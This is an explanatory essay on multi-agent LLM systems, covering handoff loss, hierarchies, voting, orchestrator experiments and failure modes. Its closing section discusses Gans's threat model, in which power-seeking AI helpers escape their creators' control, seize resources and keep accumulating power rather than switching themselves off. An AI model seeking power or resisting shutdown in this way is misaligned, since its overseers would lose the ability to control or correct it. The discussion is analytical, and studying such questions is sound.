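*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves the same for a network of agents. In the paper's model, some information is available to every agent, and some reaches only one, for example through a database search. The agents send one another messages, and the last one decides. However mistakes are scored, the network's expected loss is never lower than that of a single ideal decision maker with all the same information. Adding a critic or reviewer that only rereads what the other agents had does not change this, but one that runs a test or opens a new source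 can help.

Ao and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a chain of agents can lose. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly by itself. A chain of two agents that relayed the material in messages scored 41.2%, and a chain of five scored 22.5%, no better than guessing among four options. Three agents scored 43.5% with ordinary messages but 75.2% when they passed on probabilities for the answers. About two-thirds of the three-agent chain's loss therefore came from the form of the messages, which a designer can change.

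### One agent against several with the same budget

A team of agents usually generates more text than one agent, so it may do better only because it does more reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. Their questions required several linked facts, such as who is mayor of the town where a company's founder was born. They tested four models and five ways of organising a team. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers take them in turn, and another agent combines the results. In a debate, two agents answer separately and criticise each other before a third decides the final answer.

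| Limit on reasoning tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

These are averages over the four models and two sets of questions. The teams led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent's lead over debate was too small to matter, although the single agent also used fewer tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set, debate scored 3 to 5 points higher than the standard single agent at every token limit.

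The experiment favours the single agent in one respect, because no agent had tools. None could find information the others lacked, so dividing the work could only divide the same evidence. At the pump company, subagents are useful largely because they open files the orchestrator has not read.

Tran and Kiela say their theory assumes "perfect context utilization", and they tested what happens when that assumption fails. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the words in the context with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly ahead at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead, and even deleting many words did not. Dividing the work helped most when misleading material was mixed with the evidence.

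Even when all agents have the same evidence, the data processing inequality does not prove that one agent will do better than several. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows that messages between such agents add no information, but points out that a real model can still improve by doing more computation on what it already has. Discussion is one way to do that computation, but only experiments can show whether it works better than letting one agent think for longer.

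### A ledger that gets longer

Models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up, an effect known as context degradation. Dividing the work among agents keeps each context short, but some information is lost because each new agent starts from a summary. This is known as handoff loss. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) works out when shorter contexts are worth the handoff loss.

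In their example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. With *c* tokens in the context, the cost of a step is

*g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*

The cost of a step is the negative natural logarithm of its chance of success, so the costs of separate steps can be added. At the first transaction, *c* is 1,400, the cost is 0.009, and the agent fails about 0.9% of the time. At the hundredth, *c* is 41,000 and the agent fails about 19% of the time.

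The chance of getting every step right is e<sup>−G</sup>, where *G* is the sum of −ln(*p*) over all the steps and *p* is the chance of getting a step right if the earlier ones were right. For one agent, *G* is 0.56 over 20 transactions, which gives a 57% chance of success, and 10.8 over 100 transactions, which gives about 0.002%.

Suppose a new agent takes over after every five transactions, starting from a 300-token summary, and each handoff adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard of failure. The first agent's five transactions add 0.065. Each later agent's five transactions add 0.0725, because it also has to read the summary, and the handoff adds another 0.02. For 20 transactions, the total is 0.065 + 3 × 0.0925 = 0.3425, so the chance of success is e^−0.3425, or 71%.

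| Arrangement | 20 transactions | 100 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent throughout | 57% | 0.002% |
| New agent every 10 transactions | 67% | 12% |
| New agent every 5 transactions | 71% | 16% |
| New agent every transaction | 56% | 5% |

Changing agents after every transaction keeps the contexts shortest, but it does worse than changing every five. Over 100 transactions, the 80 extra handoffs add 1.6 to the total cost, while the shorter contexts save only about 0.4. For a long ledger, the best number of steps per agent is roughly

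√(2 × handoff loss ÷ increase in cost per step) = √(2 × 0.02 ÷ 0.002) ≈ 4.5

A better summary reduces the handoff loss, which makes more frequent handoffs worthwhile. A model that handles long contexts better should keep each job longer. If the loss per transaction stayed at 0.009 however full the context became, one agent would finish 100 transactions 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the chain of five-step agents. The theorems describe this case, because Ao and colleagues' ideal decision maker has unlimited capacity, so they do not contradict the ledger example.

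The advantage comes from the fresh context, which does not strictly require a second agent. A single agent could write itself a summary every five transactions and delete the rest, losing the same information as in a handoff. When the state of a job is small, an agent can pass on all of it. Anchan and Sen give this as the reason a chain of agents could finish a puzzle of about a million steps.

### What happened with real ledgers

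The numbers in the example are illustrative, so Anchan and Sen also measured the two effects with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Some transactions in their ledgers reversed an earlier payment and identified it only by its transaction number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the summary. The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context was under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it was over 36,000. Since 100 transactions took up less than a third of the model's context window, the model became unreliable well before it reached the maximum amount of text it accepts.

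Anchan and Sen used these failure rates and a separate measurement of handoff loss to calculate how often each arrangement should succeed. They then compared the calculated rates with 100 ledgers of each length.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted and observed | Five-step agents, predicted and observed | Exact final balance, one agent and five-step agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46%, 50% | 61%, 69% | 49%, 64% |
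| 50 | 1%, 6% | 27%, 24% | 4%, 18% |
| 100 | 0%, 0% | 7%, 11% | 0%, 10% |

The predictions leave out percentage fees, because an agent that receives a wrong balance gets the fee wrong even if its arithmetic is right. The chain did better at every length, and no prediction was off by more than nine points.

This is good evidence that the two effects explain the result for this model and task, but it leaves the turning point untested. The predicted point where the chain starts to win was 10 transactions, and the shortest ledger had 20. The estimate of handoff loss was also so uncertain that the true value could be zero. Anchan and Sen chose their method of analysis after all the runs had finished, so they did not make the predictions in advance. They also kept the model's reasoning short, and a stronger model might manage a much longer ledger alone. Even the chain got only one long ledger in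 ten exactly right, which is too few for real accounting work.

In an earlier trial with the same model, the measured harm from a long context depended on what counted as a mistake. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before short arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers hardly changed, from 5.5% to 6%. But the instructions at the very beginning asked for the answer on its own line in a set format, and the share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. This may be the more serious failure for a central system, because its owners' instructions would probably come at the start of a context that grew for weeks, and the system could keep doing competent work after it had stopped following some of them.

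### What a short report can carry

A central system that cannot read everything has to rely on reports from other agents, and how much information those reports lose depends on the task. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses two tasks that differ sharply in this respect. In one, three agents each have a sensor reading about a machine, and each reading is right 70% of the time. Each agent needs to report only a single probability, because the raw readings would add nothing. If the chance of a fault was 50% before the readings and all three indicate a fault, the odds of one are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or nearly 13 to 1.

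In the other task, one agent has an error code and another has the repair manual, which gives a yes-or-no decision for each of 64 codes. Without the code, the agent with the manual cannot tell which decision is relevant, so it would have to send all 64, which takes 64 bits. Sending the code to that agent takes only six bits. A central system can save a great deal of context in the same way, by sending a precise question to whichever agent has the source.

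That works only if the centre knows what to ask. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an example in which no single piece of evidence seems to matter by itself. Three agents each toss a coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One or two results reveal nothing about the answer, but all three settle it. If each agent reported only what seemed informative by itself, the centre would receive nothing. The fifteen-month heading was a milder case, because it looked like a layout detail to an agent asked only for figures.

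A centre can recover from a poor report if it can reopen the source. In another experiment by Ao and colleagues, agents read records of available resources and sent short reports to a planner, which had to assign the resources to jobs. The planner got five of eight assignments right. A reviewer that had only the same reports also got five right, and no reviewer could expect to do better with the information in them. A reviewer that could open the full records got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 records. The experiment had only eight cases, but its result agrees with the theory. It also suggests a more modest kind of broad awareness, in which the centre can look up any information but holds little of it at a time.

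### How many agents can report to one centre

The context window also limits how many reports the centre can read at once. A window of *W* tokens fits at most *W* ÷ *m* reports of *m* tokens each. For example, a window of 200,000 tokens fits 100 reports of 2,000 tokens, with no space left for the centre's instructions or reasoning. Shortening the reports to 200 tokens would raise the limit to 1,000, but each report would have to leave out far more.

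To direct more agents, the centre needs intermediate agents that read the reports and summarise them again. Suppose every agent writes 2,000-token reports and reads at most 100 reports from other agents.

| Levels below the centre | Agents at the bottom | Tokens they report | Tokens the centre reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 20 million | 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 2 billion | 200,000 |

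With 10,000 agents at the bottom of the hierarchy, about as many as worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, each agent's report shrinks to an average of 20 tokens by the time it reaches the centre. That is enough to state that a subsidiary is short of cash, but not to explain why. A larger context window helps less than it seems to, because a window ten times larger lets ten times as many agents report directly to the centre but also gives the centre ten times as much context to work with.

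In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) derive the same view of hierarchy from a general theory. With unlimited context, a central system that reads every report directly can never do worse than one that reads summaries. Layers are useful only because the context window is limited, and each layer can lose information.

Their simplest case is a yes-or-no answer passed along a chain. An agent that is right 90% of the time has an advantage over guessing of 0.8, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is always being right. If each message preserves nine-tenths of the remaining advantage, it falls to 0.58 after three messages, and the answer is right 79% of the time. After ten messages, the answer is right 64% of the time.

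A hierarchy can also correct errors if several agents answer the same question and each manager takes a majority vote. For groups of three, Liu and colleagues' formula for how much one layer multiplies a small advantage is

α = γ × (ρ + 1.5 × (1 − ρ))

Here γ is the share of the advantage that survives a message, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. With γ = 0.9 and independent errors, α is 1.35, and agents that are right 60% of the time can produce a final answer that is right about 99% of the time, given enough layers. With ρ = 0.8, α falls to 0.99, and each added layer moves accuracy closer to 50%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding layers to a hierarchy of copies may make its answers less accurate without anyone noticing. The theory fits voting better than ordinary delegation, in which subagents do different jobs and so can't outvote one that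 makes a mistake.

### Hayek's objection to central planning

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists debated a similar problem, whether a central planner could run an economy without market prices. Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that the necessary knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" (quoted in *Crowd Capital in Governance Contexts*, 2017). *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes this knowledge as dispersed, tied to particular situations, and often out of date before a planner can use it.

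At the pump company, a mechanic may know that one lathe needs watching on cold mornings, and a saleswoman may know that a customer is about to leave, but neither has written it down. Hayek's alternative was to let people on the spot decide and to coordinate them through prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and the company uses less of it. The price is all the information the company needs for that decision, so it doesn't have to learn which mine has closed.

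AI weakens part of this objection. Sensors, recorded meetings and cheap transcription can capture knowledge that people used to keep in their heads, and a machine can read far more of it than any planning office could. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have asked whether AI will favour central decision-making for such reasons. But the central system still has to fit that knowledge into its context before it goes out of date, and recognise what matters.

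Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, described another possibility in 2025, a fully automated firm whose AI head is copied throughout the company. Unlike a human chief executive, the AI could attend every meeting, even when several happen at once. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) builds a similar advantage into an economic model, in which every computer running an AI can use the AI's knowledge at the same time. Better managers could also reduce the number of layers in a firm's hierarchy. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that the cheapest hierarchy has no more layers with AI than without it, but only under certain conditions, including that some layers become redundant.

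Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, examine how large such a firm could grow. In their illustrative economy, adding workers lets a firm divide its work more finely but also strains everyone's attention. If *y* measures how well the workers coordinate, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

1.75 ÷ (1 − *y*) − 1

Imas and colleagues use *y* = 0.75 for ordinary specialists, which gives a best firm size of 6. The best size rises to about 16 at 0.9 and about 57 at 0.97. Once *y* reaches 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Greater skill at the work itself raises output but does not change the best size. Imas and colleagues conclude that AI could become much more competent without producing giant firms, and that a modest improvement in coordination could then produce them suddenly.

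They call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and do not offer it as a forecast. They also think today's models coordinate poorly. They think AI might still pass the threshold because copies of a model share the same weights and can hand over their entire working state, including the full context, while people have to explain themselves in words.

That would remove most of the handoff loss when one copy takes over from another, but it would help much less when a centre has to combine the work of many agents. If 100 agents each hand over 40,000 tokens of context, the centre receives 4 million tokens and must again choose between summaries and a context too long to use well. Patel's copied head has the same difficulty, because the copy in the foundry and the copy in the sales office would soon have different contexts. Copying gives a firm as many good managers as it can afford to run, but most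 decisions still fall to whichever copy has the relevant facts in its context.

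## When does central coordination work in practice?

Dividing a job among agents keeps each agent's context short but loses information at every handoff. Researchers can't predict from theory which effect will be larger on a particular job, so they have tested working systems on tasks ranging from financial research to a puzzle with a million moves. In one experiment, a central orchestrator nearly doubled the success rate on financial research but halved it on a planning task.

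### Five ways to organise the same agents

That experiment comes from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents each attempt the task, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- An orchestrator directs subagents that report only to it.
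- Agents without a leader debate until they agree.
- A hybrid has an orchestrator but also lets subagents message one another.

They ran these with nine models on six tests, except that one model was no longer available for two of the tests, which left 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same prompts, tools and limit on total steps, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

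| Test | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Searching a collection of web pages | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |

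The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks. Debate did best on office tasks (+5.6%) and web pages (+9.2%).

The agents' logs contain a possible explanation for why the results differ so much. When researching a company, a single agent went through sources one at a time and ran out of steps before covering them all. An orchestrator had one subagent read the news, another read official filings, and a third assess the company's operations, then combined the results. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. The orchestrator assigned the recipe to one subagent and the inventory to another, but only the third subagent did anything necessary, because the recipe takes one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory.

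Across all six tests, teams with an orchestrator succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%. Although both had the same limit on steps, the teams took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also report "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failures to coordinate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. They do not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. Measured by the share of tasks failed, the ratios were only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent agents failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%.

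### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and derived a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In their model, the benefit of extra agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *z*

where *z* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at *z* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

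The exact position of this threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Kim and colleagues call the effect their most robust finding, but the term that stayed significant after both of their statistical corrections instead shows that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better. The evidence for a falling benefit from extra agents was only suggestive after correction. The table also contains exceptions. An orchestrator made results worse on command-line jobs, where single agents scored well below 45%, and debate helped on office tasks, where single agents scored well above 45%.

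The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in success. A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so measuring how the agents coordinate adds very little. The full model is better at ranking the arrangements, and it picked the best one for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back, all from the same six tests. Two of the tests used only 20 tasks, and newer models have since superseded the strongest ones in the main experiment, which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

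A smaller experiment on the web-page test suggests that strong subagents matter more than a strong orchestrator. In all three companies' model families, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak ones. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator and strong subagents scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%. The subagents do most of the reading on a search task, so a good plan cannot make up for evidence they miss.

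### Teamwork or just more attempts?

A team of five agents makes several attempts at a problem, so the fair comparison is with one model that also gets several attempts. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six frameworks that automatically design a team of agents. It compared them with asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer.

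On four existing tests, the vote usually matched or beat the frameworks, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Hard mathematics was an exception, where five of the six frameworks using GPT-5 beat the vote's 33.9%. The best, MAS-Zero, scored 38.2% but cost eleven times as much as the vote, while MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6% and cost about a quarter more.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a test that should have suited a team. Each question supplies a month of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The task is to work out when each investor could have reached a certain profit, and who could have done so first or last. The calculations for different investors don't depend on one another. GPT-5 gave these results:

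| Method | Correct answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 48.5% | $147 |
| Vote among five answers | 57.0% | $478 |
| MAS-Zero | 33.8% | $9,239 |
| DyLAN | 61.3% | $1,190 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 63.0% | $910 |
| Team designed by experts | 96.5% | $555 |

In the experts' design, one agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculations using only that data. An ordinary program starts these agents, runs the investors' calculations in parallel and compares the final dates.

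The result shows that dividing work well can be extremely valuable, but the coordinator was a fixed program, not a general intelligence. The same people designed the team and the test, so they knew exactly which steps the test required. Some of the improvement may also have come from letting a program make the final comparison, but Jwalapuram and colleagues did not test that effect separately.

The automated frameworks did poorly because their teams often added little beyond what a vote would achieve. In DyLAN, agents running on GPT-5 all agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Giving the agents expert roles, such as physicist or chemist, produced slightly fewer correct answers than calling them all assistants. Half of the 14 teams designed by another framework, AFlow, just asked the same question three times and combined the answers. MAS-Orchestra did not match its method to the difficulty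 of the questions, since it sent 85% of its science questions to a debate but only 79% of the harder mathematics questions.

### Separating talk from extra computing

*PACE* separates three things a team may add: more independent answers, more thinking by one agent, and communication between agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends recording six resources for every comparison: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools. A team's gain counts as a benefit of communication only if the alternative had at least as much of the resources being compared.

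In one of the experiments he re-examined, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, averaged over 14 pairings of models and tests. A majority vote among five agents' answers was right 74.7% of the time, but after the same agents debated, they were right only 71.5% of the time. The improvement over a single answer therefore came from collecting more answers, and the debate reduced it by about 3 points.

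The audit of nine published studies found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and which also reported a result for a vote or similar method. In 53 of them, the team did no better than that method. When the alternative to a team had several attempts or a matched budget, teams did worse on average in eight studies and better in one. The nine studies include those by Kim and colleagues and by Jwalapuram and colleagues, so the audit partly reuses their evidence.

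Debate can lower accuracy because it changes right answers as well as wrong ones. If *p* is the share of agents that are right, *a* is the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent, and *b* is the chance that it misleads a right one, the share changes by

(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

and the break-even point is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Suppose discussion corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones. The break-even point is then 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while a group that starts at 85% falls to 81%. This is one possible reason for the pattern that Kim and colleagues observed, since a strong agent has more right answers to lose.

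Communication should help more when each agent has different evidence, but it does not always do so. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with divided evidence, a debating team scored lower than random guessing among four options would, and lower than agents that received irrelevant messages. Together, the debating agents had the necessary facts, but they failed to combine them.

### Why copies of one model stop helping

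Voting works by cancelling out mistakes that differ from one answer to the next. It cannot remove a mistake that every copy makes.

Suppose each copy of a model gets 30% of questions wrong. The copies' errors could all be independent, or half of each copy's errors could be shared, so that every copy gives the same wrong answer on 15% of questions.

| Copies voting | Wrong answers if errors are independent | Wrong answers if half are shared |
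|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 19% |
| 15 | 5% | 15.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% |

When the copies share errors, increasing their number from 15 to 10,000 would lower the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Anchan and Sen derive a related rule for using a limited amount of computing power. With enough copies, voting beats letting one agent think longer only if the errors all copies share are rarer than the errors one agent would still make however long it thought. If longer thinking could reduce the error rate in this example to 12%, no number of votes would match it.

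*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit in terms of "effective channels", meaning sources of evidence that do not duplicate one another. Two agents that reason almost identically count as one channel. If each new channel has a chance α of revealing something the others missed, after *K* channels the remaining uncertainty is at most (1 − α)<sup>K</sup> of the original. At α = 0.5, two channels leave at most a quarter of the original uncertainty, while sixteen copies of an agent that amount to a single channel could leave half.

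In their experiments, two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and of roughly similar ability. Mixing unequal models is riskier, since adding a different model helps only if the new evidence it provides outweighs the new mistakes it makes. Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams under an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 points below teams made up entirely of the strong model.

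### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when a task consists of tiny steps and the copies rarely make the same mistake. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, relied on both conditions to solve the Towers of Hanoi, the million-step puzzle that Anchan and Sen cite. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

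A new agent handled each move. It received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. Several copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, answered each time, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. In the simplest case, with only one plausible wrong answer at each step, the chance of finishing without an error is

(1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)<sup>k</sup>)<sup>−s</sup>

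where *p* is the chance that one answer is right, *k* is the required lead and *s* is the number of steps. If each answer is wrong one time in a thousand, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of finishing. A lead of two gives 35%, and a lead of three gives 99.9%.

This works only if the steps are small. If each agent made 1,000 moves before a vote, only 37% of its answers would be entirely correct. With 10,000 moves, about one answer in 22,000 would be correct.

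The copies' errors were not completely independent. Some moves went wrong in both of the first two votes more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because agents whose reasoning had gone wrong tended to write long answers.

The achievement was reliable execution rather than planning, because people supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. A short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good way to divide a task is a separate, open problem. In preliminary work, they had agents decide for themselves how to divide up multiplications of large numbers, with promising results.

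The puzzle also shows that a task need not split into parallel parts for central coordination to work. Every move depends on the one before, as in the Minecraft task where teams did badly. But the Minecraft jobs were short enough for one agent, while a million moves are far too many for one context window. The positions of 20 disks also fit in a short message.

### How agent teams fail

Kim and colleagues build on a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?*, which sorts 14 types of failure in agent teams into three groups: poor specification of the job, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. Here, misalignment means that agents misunderstand one another or work at cross purposes, not that they have harmful aims.

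The missing fifteen-month heading in the report on the valve maker would count as a context omission, Kim and colleagues' term for when an agent leaves out a fact that a later step needs. The rate of these errors was 16% to 25% for single agents and about 8% with an orchestrator, which could compare the subagents' reports. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, had a rate of 1.8% with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid arrangement, where agents had to follow both a leader and their peers.

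A central agent can also spread mistakes. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced a single false claim into teams of agents and tracked how many came to rely on it. The claim eventually reached every member when all messages passed through a central agent, compared with about 92% in a layered team, where agents passed work down a chain. In their fitted model of the centralised team, an agent that received the claim from one other agent had a 67% chance of adopting it in each round, which implies a 96% chance after three rounds.

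This is consistent with the lower error rates that Kim and colleagues found, because their orchestrator cross-checked the subagents' work before using it. A check at the centre protects all the agents, but if the centre accepts a false claim, it may pass that claim to every subagent in its next instructions. Xie and colleagues also found that errors become harder to correct in later rounds, because agents cite one another's repetition of a claim as support for it. The centre therefore needs to record where each claim came from, so that it does not count five reports based on one web page as five confirmations.

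### Anthropic's research agents

In the research system Anthropic described in 2025, a lead agent starts subagents that search for information in parallel. Kim and colleagues cite the company's figure that agents use 15 times as many tokens, but don't say what they are compared with. This matters because any agent that reads dozens of web pages uses far more tokens than a short chat. A gain from such a system would count as a benefit of coordination only if the single agent it was compared with had been allowed to read and think as much. According to Jwalapuram and colleagues, Anthropic's later guidance recommends using several agents where they protect each other's context, work in parallel or need different specialisms. The experts followed this guidance when they designed the team that scored 96.5%.

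The company has since used agents on a much larger scale. In September 2026, it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody had established what the system does, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

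The search suits many agents because each can examine part of a database without waiting for the others. If all 950 ran for the full 21 hours, they did nearly 20,000 hours of work, which would take one agent more than two years. But it isn't clear from the announcement how much of the result came from central coordination and how much from the number of agents.

There is also a dispute over how much people directed the search. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to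 The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). This addresses the suspicion of copying but doesn't establish how much people guided the search. If people chose which families of enzymes the agents searched, they did part of the central system's job.

### Which jobs suit a central system

The most important feature the successful cases share is that a single agent struggles because the job is too broad or too long, not because its parts are too difficult. Splitting the investor problems helped GPT-5 greatly but did almost nothing for the older GPT-4o, which scored 22.6% in the experts' team and 22.1% with a vote. GPT-4o made mistakes in the individual calculations, and a better plan did not correct them.

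The parts of the task should also depend little on one another, or agents should be able to pass on everything that matters in a short message. Financial research and database searches meet the first condition, and the Towers of Hanoi meets the second. Repairing software often meets neither, because a change in one file can break another in ways that a summary leaves out.

Central coordination also requires a way to catch bad results, whether by calculation, by checking the source or by a vote among answers that seldom share errors. Finally, it requires a good way to divide the job. In the clearest successes, people supplied that division, but a central intelligence would have to work it out for itself.

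An orchestrator would work well for finding every price-increase clause in the pump company's 4,000 supplier contracts. Agents can read different contracts and return the exact clause with its page number, and the orchestrator can check a sample. A team of agents would be poorly suited to negotiating a single contract, because each offer depends on the tone and content of everything before it. A subagent that had read only a summary might concede a point the company had already won.

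### What better models would change

Better models should make teams less useful on today's tests, because single agents will succeed more often and handle longer contexts. But they could make teams more useful on harder jobs, because a team can benefit from a plan only if its models are good enough to follow it and do their parts. On the mathematics test, the automated frameworks produced clear gains mainly with the stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only GPT-5 came close to a perfect score in the experts' team.

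The poor performance of automatically designed teams is probably the result most likely to become outdated. Several of the frameworks Jwalapuram and colleagues tested could only rearrange a few standard methods, such as voting and debate, and developers now train orchestrators directly. A useful experiment would be to test whether a current model, given the investor problems without the experts' design, produces a similar division.

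Other results do not depend on how good the models are. Agents that discuss the same evidence cannot create new evidence, and adding agents cannot speed up a job whose steps must be done in sequence. Shared errors will also remain a problem, even if they become rarer. Voting already removes most mistakes that vary between copies, so the mistakes left in a large team of copies will mostly be ones that no member can correct.

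## Would the subordinate agents keep to the aims of the system that made them?

Dividing the work well is not enough if the agents doing it pursue other aims. The alignment problem is the task of giving a machine the aims its makers intend. An AI that creates other AIs faces this problem, just as people do when they create AI.

### Why an AI might refuse to create a stronger one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over more and more resources to make them, until nothing is left for people. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that the AI would get that far, because it would first have to create another AI that it could not control.

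Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a model called the jungle economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. The paperclip AI starts with no strength. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, so to become powerful it needs one that specialises in acquiring power. A creator loses control of a new AI under three conditions:

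- The new AI's interests differ from the creator's.
- The new AI can use more resources than the creator and everyone weaker than the creator own.
- The new AI is more powerful than the creator.

An AI built to acquire power meets all three conditions. It would take the paperclip AI's wire and machines and use them to gain more power, so no paperclips would be made. The paperclip AI does better by never switching on the power-seeking AI, and therefore stays too weak to threaten anyone. It would still create research AIs to find better ways of making paperclips, because it can withhold resources from them. The research AIs have the same reason not to create a power-seeking AI.

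Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give its helper a safer goal, such as acquiring resources and handing them over. He thinks the helper would still be a threat, because it could never be certain that it had enough power or had finished its work. Switching itself off would be irreversible, so it would keep accumulating power in case it was needed.

He also recognises that a superintelligence might be better than people at controlling other AIs. Some early evidence suggests that AI can help with this. Anthropic used AI agents to look for ways of correcting ten alignment failures in other models, and described the results as "early positive signals". It did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

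The argument also depends on the helper being almost certain to turn on its creator. Suppose the paperclip AI can make a million paperclips alone, a billion with a loyal helper, and none with a disloyal one. If it maximises the expected number of paperclips, it should create the helper whenever the chance of loyalty is above one in a thousand. Gans's conclusion holds for a very cautious AI, or for one that is nearly sure to lose everything, but a reckless AI might take the risk.

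In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a shorter account for general readers, Gans emphasises his assumption that an AI has to create a new AI to improve. If it can improve itself while keeping its goal, his argument gives no reason to expect it to hold back. He thinks the greater risk is that a person will deliberately create an AI whose goal is power.

Present-day orchestrators can usually shut down their subagents, so they keep power over them. But in Gans's model, an agent's power is its control over resources, not its intelligence. If the pump company's central system gave a small payments agent sole authority over the bank account, that agent would have power over the central system even if it was much less capable.

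### Are copies easier to trust?

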